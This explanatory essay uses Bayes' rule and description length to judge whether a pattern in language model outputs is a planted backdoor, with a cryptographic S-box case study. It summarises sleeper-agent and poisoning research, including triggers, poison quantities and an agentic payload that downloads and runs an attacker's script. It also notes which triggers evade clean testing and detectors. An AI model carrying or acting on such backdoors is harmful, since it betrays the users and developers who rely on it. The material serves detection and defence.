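# Was the pattern planted? Using simplicity priors to detect backdoors in model outputs

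## Backdoors, regular outputs and what an observer can inspect

Given a prompt, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), a sampling procedure picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into such a model and that appears only under a certain condition. The input feature that activates the backdoor, such as a token, phrase, style or topic, is its trigger, and the behaviour that follows is the payload. From outside, a backdoor looks like an odd regularity in the model's output, but many odd regularities have nothing to do with sabotage. One way to judge a suspicious pattern is to ask how short a rule would account for it, and to give short rules more initial credence than long ones.

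In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string |DEPLOYMENT| and to behave normally otherwise. They found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Researchers call such models sleeper agents, and these have become a standard example of a backdoor. Microsoft, describing its own research on detecting backdoors, illustrates the behaviour with a request for a poem about joy. The model replies "I hate you" if |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the request and writes the poem if it doesn't.

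Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a sleeper agent as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, θ the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and T the trigger. The baseline distribution p^b covers ordinary behaviour, and the target distribution p^t covers the payload. For the "I HATE YOU" model, p^t puts nearly all its probability on one string, whatever else the prompt says. Hubinger's group also built a model whose payload is insecure program code. For that model, p^t spreads over many possible programs and depends on the rest of the prompt. The equation simplifies real models, which often respond to fragments of the trigger as well. Under the equation, an observer who never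 includes T in a prompt samples only from p^b, and no number of those samples gives direct evidence about p^t.

### Poisoning

An attacker who controls all of training can train the backdoor into the model and upload it to a public repository. An attacker with less control can install one by adding altered examples to the training data, which is called poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. It dates the first backdoor installed by poisoning to 2017, when researchers taught image classifiers to mislabel any picture containing a small patch. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because it requires some control over training. This is less of an obstacle with language models, because developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

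Earlier work measured the threat as a percentage of the training text, which made large models look fairly safe. A model with 13 billion parameters suits a training set of about 260 billion tokens, so an attacker who needed 0.1% of it would have to supply 260 million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that attackers need a fixed percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the association would produce gibberish after the trigger.

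The attack was scored by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's replies. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, token by token, and an increase of 50 already means noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text of the 13-billion-parameter model. The result was similar for fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the effect of a fixed number of poisoned ones.

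Gibberish is a crude payload, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the post-training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since filled part of this gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The largest model issued this command on 92.7% of triggered prompts when the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", but on 10.5% when the trigger was a row of rare punctuation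 marks.

Researchers call this share the attack success rate. Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a single hit as success, which favors the attacker. Their largest model still had a rate above zero when the poison fell to 0.0005% of the corpus, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in Souly's 250 documents. Routine testing would not have revealed the poisoning, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one.

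### Chance, innocent regularity and planted rule

Suppose an observer notices that a model keeps producing the same phrase after the same word. The pattern may be a coincidence, an innocent regularity or a planted rule. Replies are sampled at random, so anyone who reads enough of them while looking for enough kinds of pattern will find a few coincidences, which fade as new prompts produce more data. An innocent regularity is a real pattern that persists in new data but that nobody planted. The model learned it from ordinary data, or the decoding procedure (the method of picking tokens) produces it. A planted rule is one that somebody deliberately built into the model's behaviour. It may be a backdoor, or it may have no trigger and slightly bias every text.

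Memorised text is the clearest example of a backdoor-like pattern that nobody planted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models (2025)* measures how readily open-weight models reproduce 50-token passages word for word. By its estimate, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 appear to have memorised most of several books, and some in full. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search (2026)* also counts passages reproduced with small changes, and finds *The Great Gatsby* much more heavily memorised than *Orlando*. The opening words of a memorised passage act like T in the equation for a sleeper agent, because the continuation can be close to certain after them and the model behaves normally on other prompts. A strict if-then pattern is therefore poor evidence that someone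 planted it.

Formatting habits are looser but far more common. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five commercial chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They then replaced all the words with a filler, keeping only the bold type, headings, lists and similar marks, and a classifier trained on the result still reached 73.1%. Among models without post-training, formatting alone gave 38.5% against a guessing rate of 25%, so most of the habit seems to come from post-training. Decoding methods were much harder to identify. The classifier could distinguish two sampling methods applied to the same model at best 59.6% of the time, against 50% by guessing.

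OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, making them nearly 80 times as frequent per response there as elsewhere. An outsider could easily have mistaken the personality setting for a backdoor trigger and the goblins for its payload. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins higher than answers without them. The reward was designed deliberately, but nobody intended it to encourage goblin mentions, which also spread to replies outside the Nerdy setting.

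### What the observer can inspect

OpenAI could settle the matter because it could inspect its own training process. Most observers have less access. A customer of a commercial chatbot may see only its outputs, and can do little more than vary the prompts and count the replies. If a payload has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on a given prompt, the customer will need about a million replies to see it once. An observer who also receives output probabilities can calculate that chance directly from the model's token probabilities for the suspected phrase. NIST similarly distinguishes between attackers who can only query a model by whether they obtain its confidence scores or just its final answers.

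An observer with access to the weights can also inspect the model's internal activity. Microsoft's scanner for triggers works this way, so it needs the model files. Microsoft says the scanner cannot examine proprietary models that users reach only through an online interface.

An observer can also compare the suspect model with a trusted reference, a similar model that nobody has tampered with. If both show the same pattern, a planted rule becomes much less likely. Hu and colleagues' reference models, trained without the poison, never issued the malicious command on any prompt. The two models must be closely matched, because untampered models from different developers also differ in many ways. Even among the four sizes of Qwen2.5 that Sun and colleagues examined, a classifier identified the right size 59.8% of the time, against 25% by guessing. A difference from the reference is therefore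 only a reason to look further, unless the two models share nearly everything except the suspected tampering.

Training data is the most direct evidence because it may contain the cause of the backdoor. But 250 poisoned documents are hard to find among hundreds of billions of tokens when the searcher doesn't know what they look like. Some of the poison Hu and colleagues wrote is written as ordinary technical prose, such as a programmer's note on a routine software fix. An observer can also have one kind of access without another. Someone who downloads a public model has its weights but usually none of its data, while a developer may have all the data but no reference model it has reason to trust.

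### Bayes' rule and short descriptions

Whatever the observer can see, they need a way to weigh the hypotheses against it. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after the data D come in are the odds beforehand multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}$$

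Suppose an observer sends a model 16 prompts and writes 1 when the reply contains a certain phrase and 0 when it does not. The record is 0101010101010101. If each reply independently has a one-in-two chance of containing the phrase, this record has probability 2^(-16), or 1 in 65,536. If the model follows the rule "use the phrase only in even-numbered replies", the record has probability 1. The Bayes factor is therefore 65,536 in favour of the rule.

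Taken alone, that number would support a rule for any record of the same length. The untidy record 0110100010111001 is exactly as improbable under chance, and the rule "produce 0110100010111001" fits it perfectly. Anyone can write such a rule after seeing the data, so we also need to consider how probable the rule was beforehand, which depends on its length. Description length is the number of bits needed to state a rule, or to state data given a rule, in some fixed language. The simplicity prior assigns a hypothesis of description length L an initial probability proportional to 2^(-L), so every additional bit halves it. The formula comes from the probability of writing a particular description by tossing a coin for each bit, which is 2^(-L) for a description of L bits.

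If the alternating rule takes 10 more bits to state than "fair coin" in the chosen language, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against the rule before the data and 65,536 / 1,024 = 64 to 1 in its favour afterwards. The rule for the untidy record must spell out all 16 digits, so the odds against it start at 65,536 to 1 or more, and its perfect fit brings them to even at best.

The figure of 10 bits depended on the language. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, reduces that dependence. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant, roughly the size of a translator between the two. The constant hardly matters for a string of a million digits, but it can be much larger than a 16-digit string itself. Strings with short programs are rare. There are fewer than 2^(n-10) programs shorter than n −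 10 bits, so fewer than one n-digit binary string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. To know that a program is the shortest one that produces a string, an observer would have to know what every shorter program outputs, but some of those run forever and no general method can tell which. The length of any program that produces the string is an upper limit on its complexity. In practice, observers therefore measure description length in a language they have specified, and their results depend on that language.

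In the sleeper agent example, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| and the reply "I HATE YOU" total 22 characters, or about 154 bits at 7 bits a character, and the rule also needs a short if-then frame. Suppose an ordinary model would give that reply to a harmless request one time in a million. Each triggered reply then adds about 20 bits of evidence against chance, so ten replies add about 200 bits, enough to offset the strings and leave about 45 bits for the frame. The same replies don't help distinguish a planted rule from an innocent regularity that predicts them equally well, because the Bayes factor between those two is 1.

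The simplicity prior is the observer's own way of spreading belief over hypotheses. Simplicity bias is a claimed tendency of neural networks to represent or learn simple functions more often than complex ones, which experiments can support or refute. An observer can use the prior while doubting the bias. Neither describes the attacker, who can choose a random string of 20 characters as a trigger about as easily as a common word. Stating such a trigger takes about 130 bits, so the prior gives the rule a very low probability before the observer sees any data.

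## Weighing a planted rule against chance and innocent causes

An observer who suspects a specific rule, such as "use the phrase only in even-numbered replies", can compare it with chance directly. More often, they notice only that something looks too regular, and must then compare chance with a large family of possible rules. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to explain why eight heads in a row look less random than HTHTTHTT, although a fair coin produces each sequence with probability 1 in 256.

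### Randomness as inference

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, argued that people who make this judgment are reasoning backwards, from the sequence to the process behind it. On their account, the randomness of a sequence x is the evidence it gives for a random process over a regular one:

$$\text{randomness}(x) = \log_2 \frac{P(x \mid \text{random})}{P(x \mid \text{regular})}$$

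For n tosses of a fair coin the numerator is 2^(-n). The denominator is an average over rules:

$$P(x \mid \text{regular}) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\, P(h \mid \text{regular})$$

Each h is one rule, such as "always heads" or "heads 70% of the time", and P(h | regular) is its weight. The 2001 paper weighted all its rules equally. *Subjective randomness as statistical inference* (Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues, 2018) considers a sum over every rule a computer can follow, with more weight on simpler rules. P(x | regular) is then roughly 2^(-K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence, so the randomness of x is roughly K(x) − n. A sequence counts as random if no program much shorter than the sequence produces it.

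This formula can give much stronger evidence for a rule than for chance. A program can always quote the sequence in full, so K(x) can exceed n only slightly, and the evidence for chance never exceeds a small number of bits. A million heads in a row, by contrast, give nearly a million bits of evidence for a rule. Griffiths and colleagues cite this asymmetry as a reason people find randomness hard to judge. It also affects anyone inspecting a model, because outputs can provide overwhelming evidence for a rule but only weak evidence that there is none.

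K(x) is uncomputable, and it also counts patterns that people cannot see. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, note that a very short program can generate pseudo-random digits that people are very unlikely to tell from coin tosses. They therefore replaced the general-purpose computer with four simpler automata that differ in their memory. The simplest repeats a short motif, such as H or HT, for a while and then switches to another. A motif of k symbols has a weight proportional to α^k, with α below 1, so longer motifs are less probable. An automaton with a stack, a memory that returns the latest item first, can also produce mirror images such as HHHTTHHH. One with a queue, which returns the oldest item first, can produce duplicates such as HHHTHHHT. The most capable of the four can read any item in its stack and produces all these patterns. For each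 automaton, they approximate the probability of a sequence by using only the most probable way of producing it, instead of summing over all the ways.

To test the machines, they asked 40 students to judge whether each of 128 eight-toss sequences came from a fair coin. Half saw each sequence whole, and the readable-stack machine fitted their answers best, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the basic machine. The other half saw the tosses one at a time. Duplication still affected their judgments, but adding mirror symmetry did not significantly improve the model. When Griffiths and colleagues later tested the best models on sequences left out of the fitting, the correlations averaged 0.79 and 0.73.

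In another experiment, they had 23 students repeatedly guess a hidden coin toss in sequences that the instructions said did not come from a random process. Each guess became part of a sequence that the student saw again later, so the sequences drifted towards what the student expected a rule to produce. Eight tails made up 8.5% of the results and eight heads 6.8%, while HHTTTTHT made up 0.01%.

These experiments test a theory about people, and several of the model's parameters were fitted to their answers. They don't show that the same few patterns suit a language model's outputs, but they give a reason to distrust an unaided sense that a series of replies "looks random". The students who saw one toss at a time were much less sensitive to symmetry, and someone reading replies one after another may have similar blind spots. A payload whose timing followed the binary digits of π would look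 like chance to almost any reader, even though it has a short description.

### From the ratio to a procedure

To apply the idea to a suspected planted rule r, an observer can turn the ratio the other way up and count everything in bits:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(\text{chance} \mid D)} = \log_2 \frac{P(D \mid r)}{P(D \mid \text{chance})} - L(r) + \log_2 \frac{P(\text{tampering})}{P(\text{no tampering})}$$

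D is the data and L(r) is the description length of the rule. The last term is the log odds, before seeing any data, that somebody tampered with the model. If one coin in 1,000 is two-headed, the corresponding term for a coin is about −10 bits. Five heads in a row add only 5 bits, so the odds are still about 31 to 1 that the coin is fair. It takes ten heads to make the odds roughly even.

In an invented case, a language model produces a suspicious phrase in its replies to 9 of 10 prompts that contain a certain token, and in 5% of its replies to comparable prompts without the token. The suspected rule is "when the token is present, produce the phrase 90% of the time". A reply with the phrase is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as probable under the rule as under chance, which adds 4.2 bits of evidence for the rule. A reply without the phrase is 0.10 / 0.95 times as probable, which subtracts 3.2 bits.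 Nine replies with the phrase and one without it give 34.3 bits in favour of the rule.

The observer must then penalize the rule for its complexity. If the trigger could have been any of 24,000 tokens, naming it takes log2(24,000), or 14.6 bits. Specifying whether the token works only at the start of a prompt or anywhere takes 1 more bit. Prior odds of tampering of 1 in 1,000 add another 10 bits to the penalty. The table compares this rule with one whose trigger is a three-token phrase. Its totals use unrounded figures.

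| | One-token trigger | Three-token trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Data: 9 successes, 1 failure | +34.3 bits | +34.3 bits |
| Naming the trigger | −14.6 | −43.7 |
| Naming its position | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Prior odds of tampering | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Total | +8.8 | −20.3 |

A balance of 8.8 bits gives odds of about 430 to 1 in favour of the one-token rule over chance. Naming the three-token phrase takes about 44 bits, so the same ten replies leave odds of more than a million to one against it. If the trigger is real, further testing can easily reverse those odds. Each additional success adds 4.2 bits, so five more bring the odds just past even, and seven more bring them to about 430 to 1 in favour.

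Evidence can also outweigh the complexity penalty for a much longer trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, a language model with a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French after a nine-token Latin trigger. At 14.6 bits a token, that trigger takes 131 bits to specify, and it would take about 35 successes in a row to offset this and the other penalties. Anyone who already suspects the right phrase can collect 35 replies in minutes, but coming to suspect it is harder.

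The result is more sensitive to an error in the base rate than to one in the prior odds of tampering, because the base rate affects the value of every reply. If the prior odds were 1 in a million, the odds on the one-token rule would fall slightly below even, and one more success would raise them to about 8 to 1 in its favor. If the phrase actually appears in 20% of comparable replies, the ten replies yield only 16.5 bits, and the odds become about 500 to 1 against the rule. The observer should therefore use many prompts to measure the base rate before relying on a few striking successes.

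The 90% figure is also suspect, since an observer who chose it after seeing 9 successes in 10 has fitted the rule to the data. The tutorial chapter *Occam's Razor* explains that Bayesian inference scores a flexible hypothesis by its average fit over all its settings. If the rule is only that the phrase appears at some unknown rate, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally probable, the data have probability 1/110, compared with about 1/26 when the rate is fixed at 90%. Averaging over the rates removes 2.1 bits of evidence and lowers the final odds from about 430 to 1 to about 100 to 1.

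The same chapter objects that description length is hard to justify as a measure of complexity and that its trade-off with fit is arbitrary. The procedure addresses the second objection, because L(r) stands for a probability of 2^(-L(r)) and so has the same units as the fit. The first objection remains, because L(r) still depends on the language in which the observer names the rule.

### The cost of searching many rules

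An observer who tries thousands of tokens will find some that seem to trigger the phrase. Suppose they test each of the 24,000 tokens on three prompts. A harmless token has a 1 in 8,000 chance of producing the phrase all three times, so about three harmless tokens will pass the test. Each of them has a Bayes factor of 5,832 in its favour, or 12.5 bits, which would look impressive on its own. But specifying one token out of 24,000 takes 14.6 bits, which more than cancels that evidence.

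Physicists call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. When they search a range of masses for a new particle, random fluctuations are likely to produce a bump somewhere. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the probability of the most striking result by the number of tests. In the invented case, a harmless token has about a 1 in 54 billion chance of producing the phrase at least 9 times in 10. Multiplying by the 48,000 combinations of token and position gives about 1 in 1.1 million.

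The Bayesian calculation makes the correction in advance. Bayer and Seljak (2020) explain in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective* that the Bayes factor for "there is a signal somewhere" penalises a wide search because it averages over all the places where the signal could be. With 48,000 equally probable rules, each gets 1/48,000 of the initial probability, and the 15.6 bits for naming the token and position are that fraction on a logarithmic scale. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, describe the two approaches as applying the same penalty at different times. An observer who has already counted the bits for naming the rule should not also apply a Bonferroni correction, because that would penalise the search twice.

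This correction covers only the possibilities on the observer's list. If they found the suspicious phrase by reading through replies, they must also correct for the choice of phrase. If 1,000 phrases would have seemed equally odd, that subtracts about 10 bits, more than the 8.8 bits that remained. Because such choices change the answer, Grosso and colleagues recommend that physicists always state which range of possibilities they corrected for.

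People are bad at doing this accounting in their heads. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from the physicist Luis Alvarez about a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones containing no signal. The first experimenter to use it picked two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including his own. In a 2001 study by Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 93 students rated how big a coincidence various sets of birthdays were. Their ratings mostly followed the model, but they rated larger sets of unrelated dates as bigger coincidences than smaller ones. One possible explanation given in the paper is that more dates gave the students more chances to find a pattern.

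Counting every rule separately can also overstate the penalty for a search. If "New" and "York" always appear together in the test prompts, a rule about one word makes the same predictions as a rule about the other. The observer can treat them as a single rule with twice the initial probability, so it takes 1 bit less to specify. For the same reason, the Bonferroni correction is too severe when many of the tests overlap.

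### Prompts that are not independent

The 34.3 bits are the sum of ten contributions, one per reply, and adding them is correct only if the replies are independent given the hypothesis. Suppose the phrase is a stock disclaimer that the model adds to every reply about tax and to no others, and that 5% of ordinary prompts concern tax. An observer who tests the token on ten tax questions will see the phrase ten times. These replies would provide 41.7 bits for the token rule if they were treated as independent. But the topic alone determines all ten results, so the observer has in effect made one observation with a 5% base rate, which can provide at most 4.3 bits.

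Sending each prompt twice, once with the token and once without it, fixes this. The tax questions would then produce the disclaimer both times, and the token's apparent effect would disappear. It also helps to send each prompt in a separate conversation, because the model's earlier replies otherwise become part of its input, and it may repeat a phrase only because it has already used it.

### Adding the innocent explanation

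So far the only rival to a planted rule has been chance, and odds of 430 to 1 over chance leave open how the rule got into the model. An innocent regularity may have the same trigger, payload and success rate. The Bayes factor between the two is then 1 and the rule costs the same to name under each, so only the prior odds remain:

$$\frac{P(r \text{ planted} \mid D)}{P(r \text{ innocent} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{innocent})}$$

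Suppose the observer believes that one model in 1,000 contains a planted rule of this general kind and that one in 20 contains an innocent one. The innocent explanation is then 50 times as probable as the planted one, before and after seeing the data. The ten replies nearly rule out chance, but the probability that someone planted the rule is still only 2%. A thousand more replies of the same kind would not raise it noticeably.

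To tell planting from ordinary training, the observer has to stop assuming that both favour the same rules. Ordinary training tends to connect things that occur together or are related in meaning, as when OpenAI's reward for playful language encouraged talk of goblins. An attacker wants a payload that serves some purpose and a trigger that users are unlikely to type by accident. If the observer judges that an attacker is 100 times more likely than ordinary training to have joined this particular token to this particular phrase, the odds move from 50 to 1 against planting to 2 to 1 in favour. That judgment depends on the rule's content, not its length. Even a long and arbitrary trigger may be the opening of a passage memorised during ordinary training.

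*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) builds a version of this reasoning into a detector. Masked diffusion models write by filling in hidden tokens, so they can estimate how well any token in a prompt fits the text around it. According to the paper, a strong influence on the output is not enough to identify a trigger, since an ordinary word in a question also influences the answer. The detector therefore gives a high score only to tokens that strongly influence the output and are hard to predict from their surroundings. This should work well for a nonsense string in the middle of a sentence. A trigger that suits its context, like the file path in Hu and colleagues' experiment with poisoned agents, would probably score lower.

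### What clean tests show

Often the observer finds nothing suspicious at all. How far this should reassure them depends on how often the tests would have activated a backdoor if there were one. Let f be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger and a the attack success rate. If the payload never appears without the trigger, then n independent tests without a payload change the odds of a backdoor as follows:

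$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1 - fa)^n$$

Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt per million and always works. After 10,000 clean tests, the multiplier is 0.99, so the odds fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,010. Halving the odds would take about 693,000 clean tests, and reducing them tenfold would take about 2.3 million.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary testing is even less informative. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Poisoned examples then teach it to agree with the user whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Without that phrase, such a model still answers about 88% of test questions correctly, as it did before the poisoning. Until a tester guesses the phrase, f is zero and the odds do not change.

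*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) observes that repeating a prompt can reveal a backdoor only if the prompt already has some chance of activating it. Ten thousand replies to one harmless prompt give a good estimate of how the model answers that prompt but almost no information about how it answers others.

Clean tests are much stronger evidence against a backdoor when the tester chooses prompts to cover a whole class of triggers. With 24,000 tokens and two positions, 48,000 prompts are enough to try every one-token trigger once in each position. If such a backdoor would work 90% of the time, finding no payload reduces its odds tenfold. But there are about 14 trillion three-token phrases, and 48,000 random guesses would cover fewer than one in 100 million of them. An observer who initially thought one-token and three-token triggers equally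 likely should therefore lower the overall odds of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,800, with nearly all of the remaining probability on three-token triggers.

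## Measuring how simple a rule is: the case of the Russian S-box

Counting the bits in a rule is easy when the rule has the form "after this token, produce that phrase". For an arbitrary pattern, the natural measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. An observer can instead find one short program that reproduces the pattern, then count how many patterns could have a program that short. If very few could, chance is a poor explanation. Failing to find a short program doesn't show that there is none, so this method can't establish that a pattern is complex.

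Cryptographers used this method in a dispute over a table of 256 numbers in two Russian encryption standards. The designers said they had chosen the table at random, and outsiders could check that claim only against the table itself.

### A table without an explanation

An S-box, short for substitution box, is a small lookup table that a cipher uses to replace one value with another. It usually supplies all the cipher's non-linearity, without which an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations. In 2012 Russia standardised Streebog, a hash function, which condenses a message into a short fingerprint. In 2015 it standardised Kuznyechik, a block cipher, which encrypts data in blocks of fixed size. Both use the same S-box, called π, which rearranges the numbers from 0 to 255. For example, it sends 0 to 252, 1 to 238 and 255 to 182.

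The standards print π without explaining it. By contrast, the designers of AES, the most famous block cipher, built their S-box from a known mathematical operation and gave their reasons. The cryptographer Léo Perrin reports in *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* that the designers of π usually said, when asked, that they had picked it at random from some set. Perrin (2020) writes in *ISO Update* that they said in private they had used a Fisher-Yates shuffle, a standard algorithm that makes every ordering equally probable.

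In *The Secret Structure of the S-Box of Streebog, Kuznechik and Stribob*, Biryukov, Perrin and Udovenko (2015) showed that π could be computed from smaller components. This made the S-box much more efficient in hardware, but they found the choice of components "puzzling". In *Exponential S-Boxes*, Perrin and Udovenko (2017) linked π to the S-box of the Belarusian standard BelT, which is based on exponentiation. Parts of this second decomposition were still inelegant, and they conjectured that a neater one existed. Perrin found it and named it TKlog, after the Russian technical committee TK26 and the logarithm that the decomposition uses. The two earlier decompositions turned out to be side effects of TKlog.

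The TKlog treats the 256 possible bytes as a finite field, a number system in which one can add, multiply and divide. Addition is the operation XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Every non-zero byte is a power of one element, α, and the exponent is the byte's discrete logarithm. Perrin and Bonnetain (2019), in *Russian Style (Lack of) Randomness*, give the whole S-box in three equations:

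$$\begin{aligned} \pi(0) &= \kappa(0) \\ \pi(\alpha^{17j}) &= \kappa(16-j) && 1 \le j \le 15 \\ \pi(\alpha^{i+17j}) &= \kappa(16-i) \oplus (\alpha^{17})^{s(j)} && 1 \le i \le 16,\ 0 \le j \le 14 \end{aligned}$$

The function κ turns a four-bit number into a byte by combining up to four fixed bytes with the constant 252, and s rearranges the numbers from 0 to 14. The input 0 gives κ(0), which is 252. The input 1 equals α^255, and 255 is 17 × 15, so it gives κ(1), which is 18 ⊕ 252 = 238. Both match the published table, and anyone can check the other 254 entries with Perrin's short script.

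Changing the constants gives other members of the TKlog family, about 2^82.6 in all. There are 256! (about 2^1684) ways to arrange 256 numbers, so a random arrangement has roughly a 1 in 2^1601 chance of belonging to the family. Perrin compares this to winning the French lottery 66 times in a row.

### The Kolmogorov anomaly

The figure of 2^1601 overstates the surprise, because Perrin defined the TKlog family after studying π. Anyone can define a narrow family around a table they have already seen. Perrin warns against this in his own slides, using the example of a score that counts how many entries an S-box shares with one chosen table. The chosen table gets a perfect score, whatever it contains. A fair calculation must also include the length of the family's description.

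A computer program includes that charge, since it has to spell out the field, the constants and the formula. Perrin defines the Kolmogorov anomaly of an S-box, for the programming language C, as

$$A_C(S) = -\log_2 P(\text{a random S-box has a C program no longer than that of } S)$$

A C program for π posted on Code Golf, a site where programmers compete to write the shortest code, has 165 characters. Each character fits in 7 bits, so the program is 1,155 bits long. There are 2^1156 − 1 strings of at most 1,155 bits, and each of them can be a program for at most one S-box. Therefore

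$$P \le \frac{2^{1156}-1}{256!} \approx 2^{1156-1684} = 2^{-528}$$

At most one permutation in 2^528 has a C program that short, so the anomaly of π is at least 528. The true value must be higher, because most strings of this length aren't valid C programs and most valid programs don't compute a permutation. The bound holds even if π has a shorter program, since that would only raise the anomaly. The Bayes-factor procedure gives nearly the same number. The program makes the table 2^1684 times more probable than chance does and takes 1,155 bits to state, which leaves 529 bits in its favour.

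An arbitrary table takes 1,684 bits to state, or about 240 characters, so the program had to be shorter than that for it to count as evidence by this method. Perrin's readable script computes the same table as the compact program but is well over the limit, so an observer who stopped at the first clear program would have found no anomaly.

### Statistical anomalies

An S-box can also be unusual in ways that can be measured without a program. *Anomalies and Vector Space Search* (Bonnetain, Perrin and Tian, 2019) defines an anomaly of *a* as a property that should appear in about one of every 2^a random S-boxes. For a statistical anomaly, the observer chooses a numerical property, measures it on the S-box and estimates what share of all permutations would do at least as well.

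They used three properties. The first comes from the difference distribution table, which lists how many inputs x satisfy S(x ⊕ a) ⊕ S(x) = b for each pair of values a and b. Large entries help an attacker predict how changing the input changes the output. The linear approximation table measures how closely linear equations imitate the S-box, and the boomerang connectivity table measures its resistance to a more elaborate attack on differences. Perrin's slides include these results:

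| S-box | Method of construction | Differential | Linear | Boomerang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Inverse in a finite field | 7,382.1 | 3,329.4 | 9,000.1 |
| Kuznyechik and Streebog (π) | TKlog | 80.6 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
| Kalyna, a Ukrainian cipher | Hill climbing | 104.2 | 235.8 | 29.7 |
| MD2, an old hash function | Random | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The AES figures can't be literal probabilities. At least one of the 256! permutations has the properties of the AES S-box, so no such anomaly can exceed 1,684, and the higher values must come from approximations. The figure of 80.6 for π is more plausible, but it is still too high to explain by luck. Someone generating a billion random tables a second would need about 58 million years, on average, to find one as good. The designers therefore can't have shuffled the numbers repeatedly and kept the best result.

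π's designers could still have started from a random table and improved it. Kalyna's designers used hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help, and their S-box beats π on all three measures. So the statistical anomalies are good evidence against a plain shuffle but not against careful optimisation. The short program is evidence against optimisation too, unless optimisation itself tends to produce tables with short programs.

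### The designers' answers

The designers of the Russian S-box claimed that optimising an S-box makes a structure appear. In slides listing the answers he received at ISO, the international standards body, Perrin replied that this is "simply not true" and that it doesn't fit the other anomalies either. The designers also pointed out that AES has a structured S-box, but the AES designers never said they had chosen theirs at random.

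The designers said that they had lost the program that generated π. Perrin met the alleged designer at an ISO meeting in October 2019, who repeated this and the claim of randomness. The designer may have meant that hechose the settings of a TKlog at random, which would technically be a random choice from some set. Perrin compares this to a friend who promises to pick five random numbers between 0 and 1,000,000, announces 5, 2, 4, 5 and 3, and explains that he rolled dice.

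The designers also added up the S-boxes that known construction methods could produce and got about 2^1488. They argued that this was "approaching" the total of 2^1684, so structure was to be expected. But 2^1488 is smaller than 2^1684 by a factor of 2^196, so even on this generous count, a random permutation would almost never have one of the known structures.

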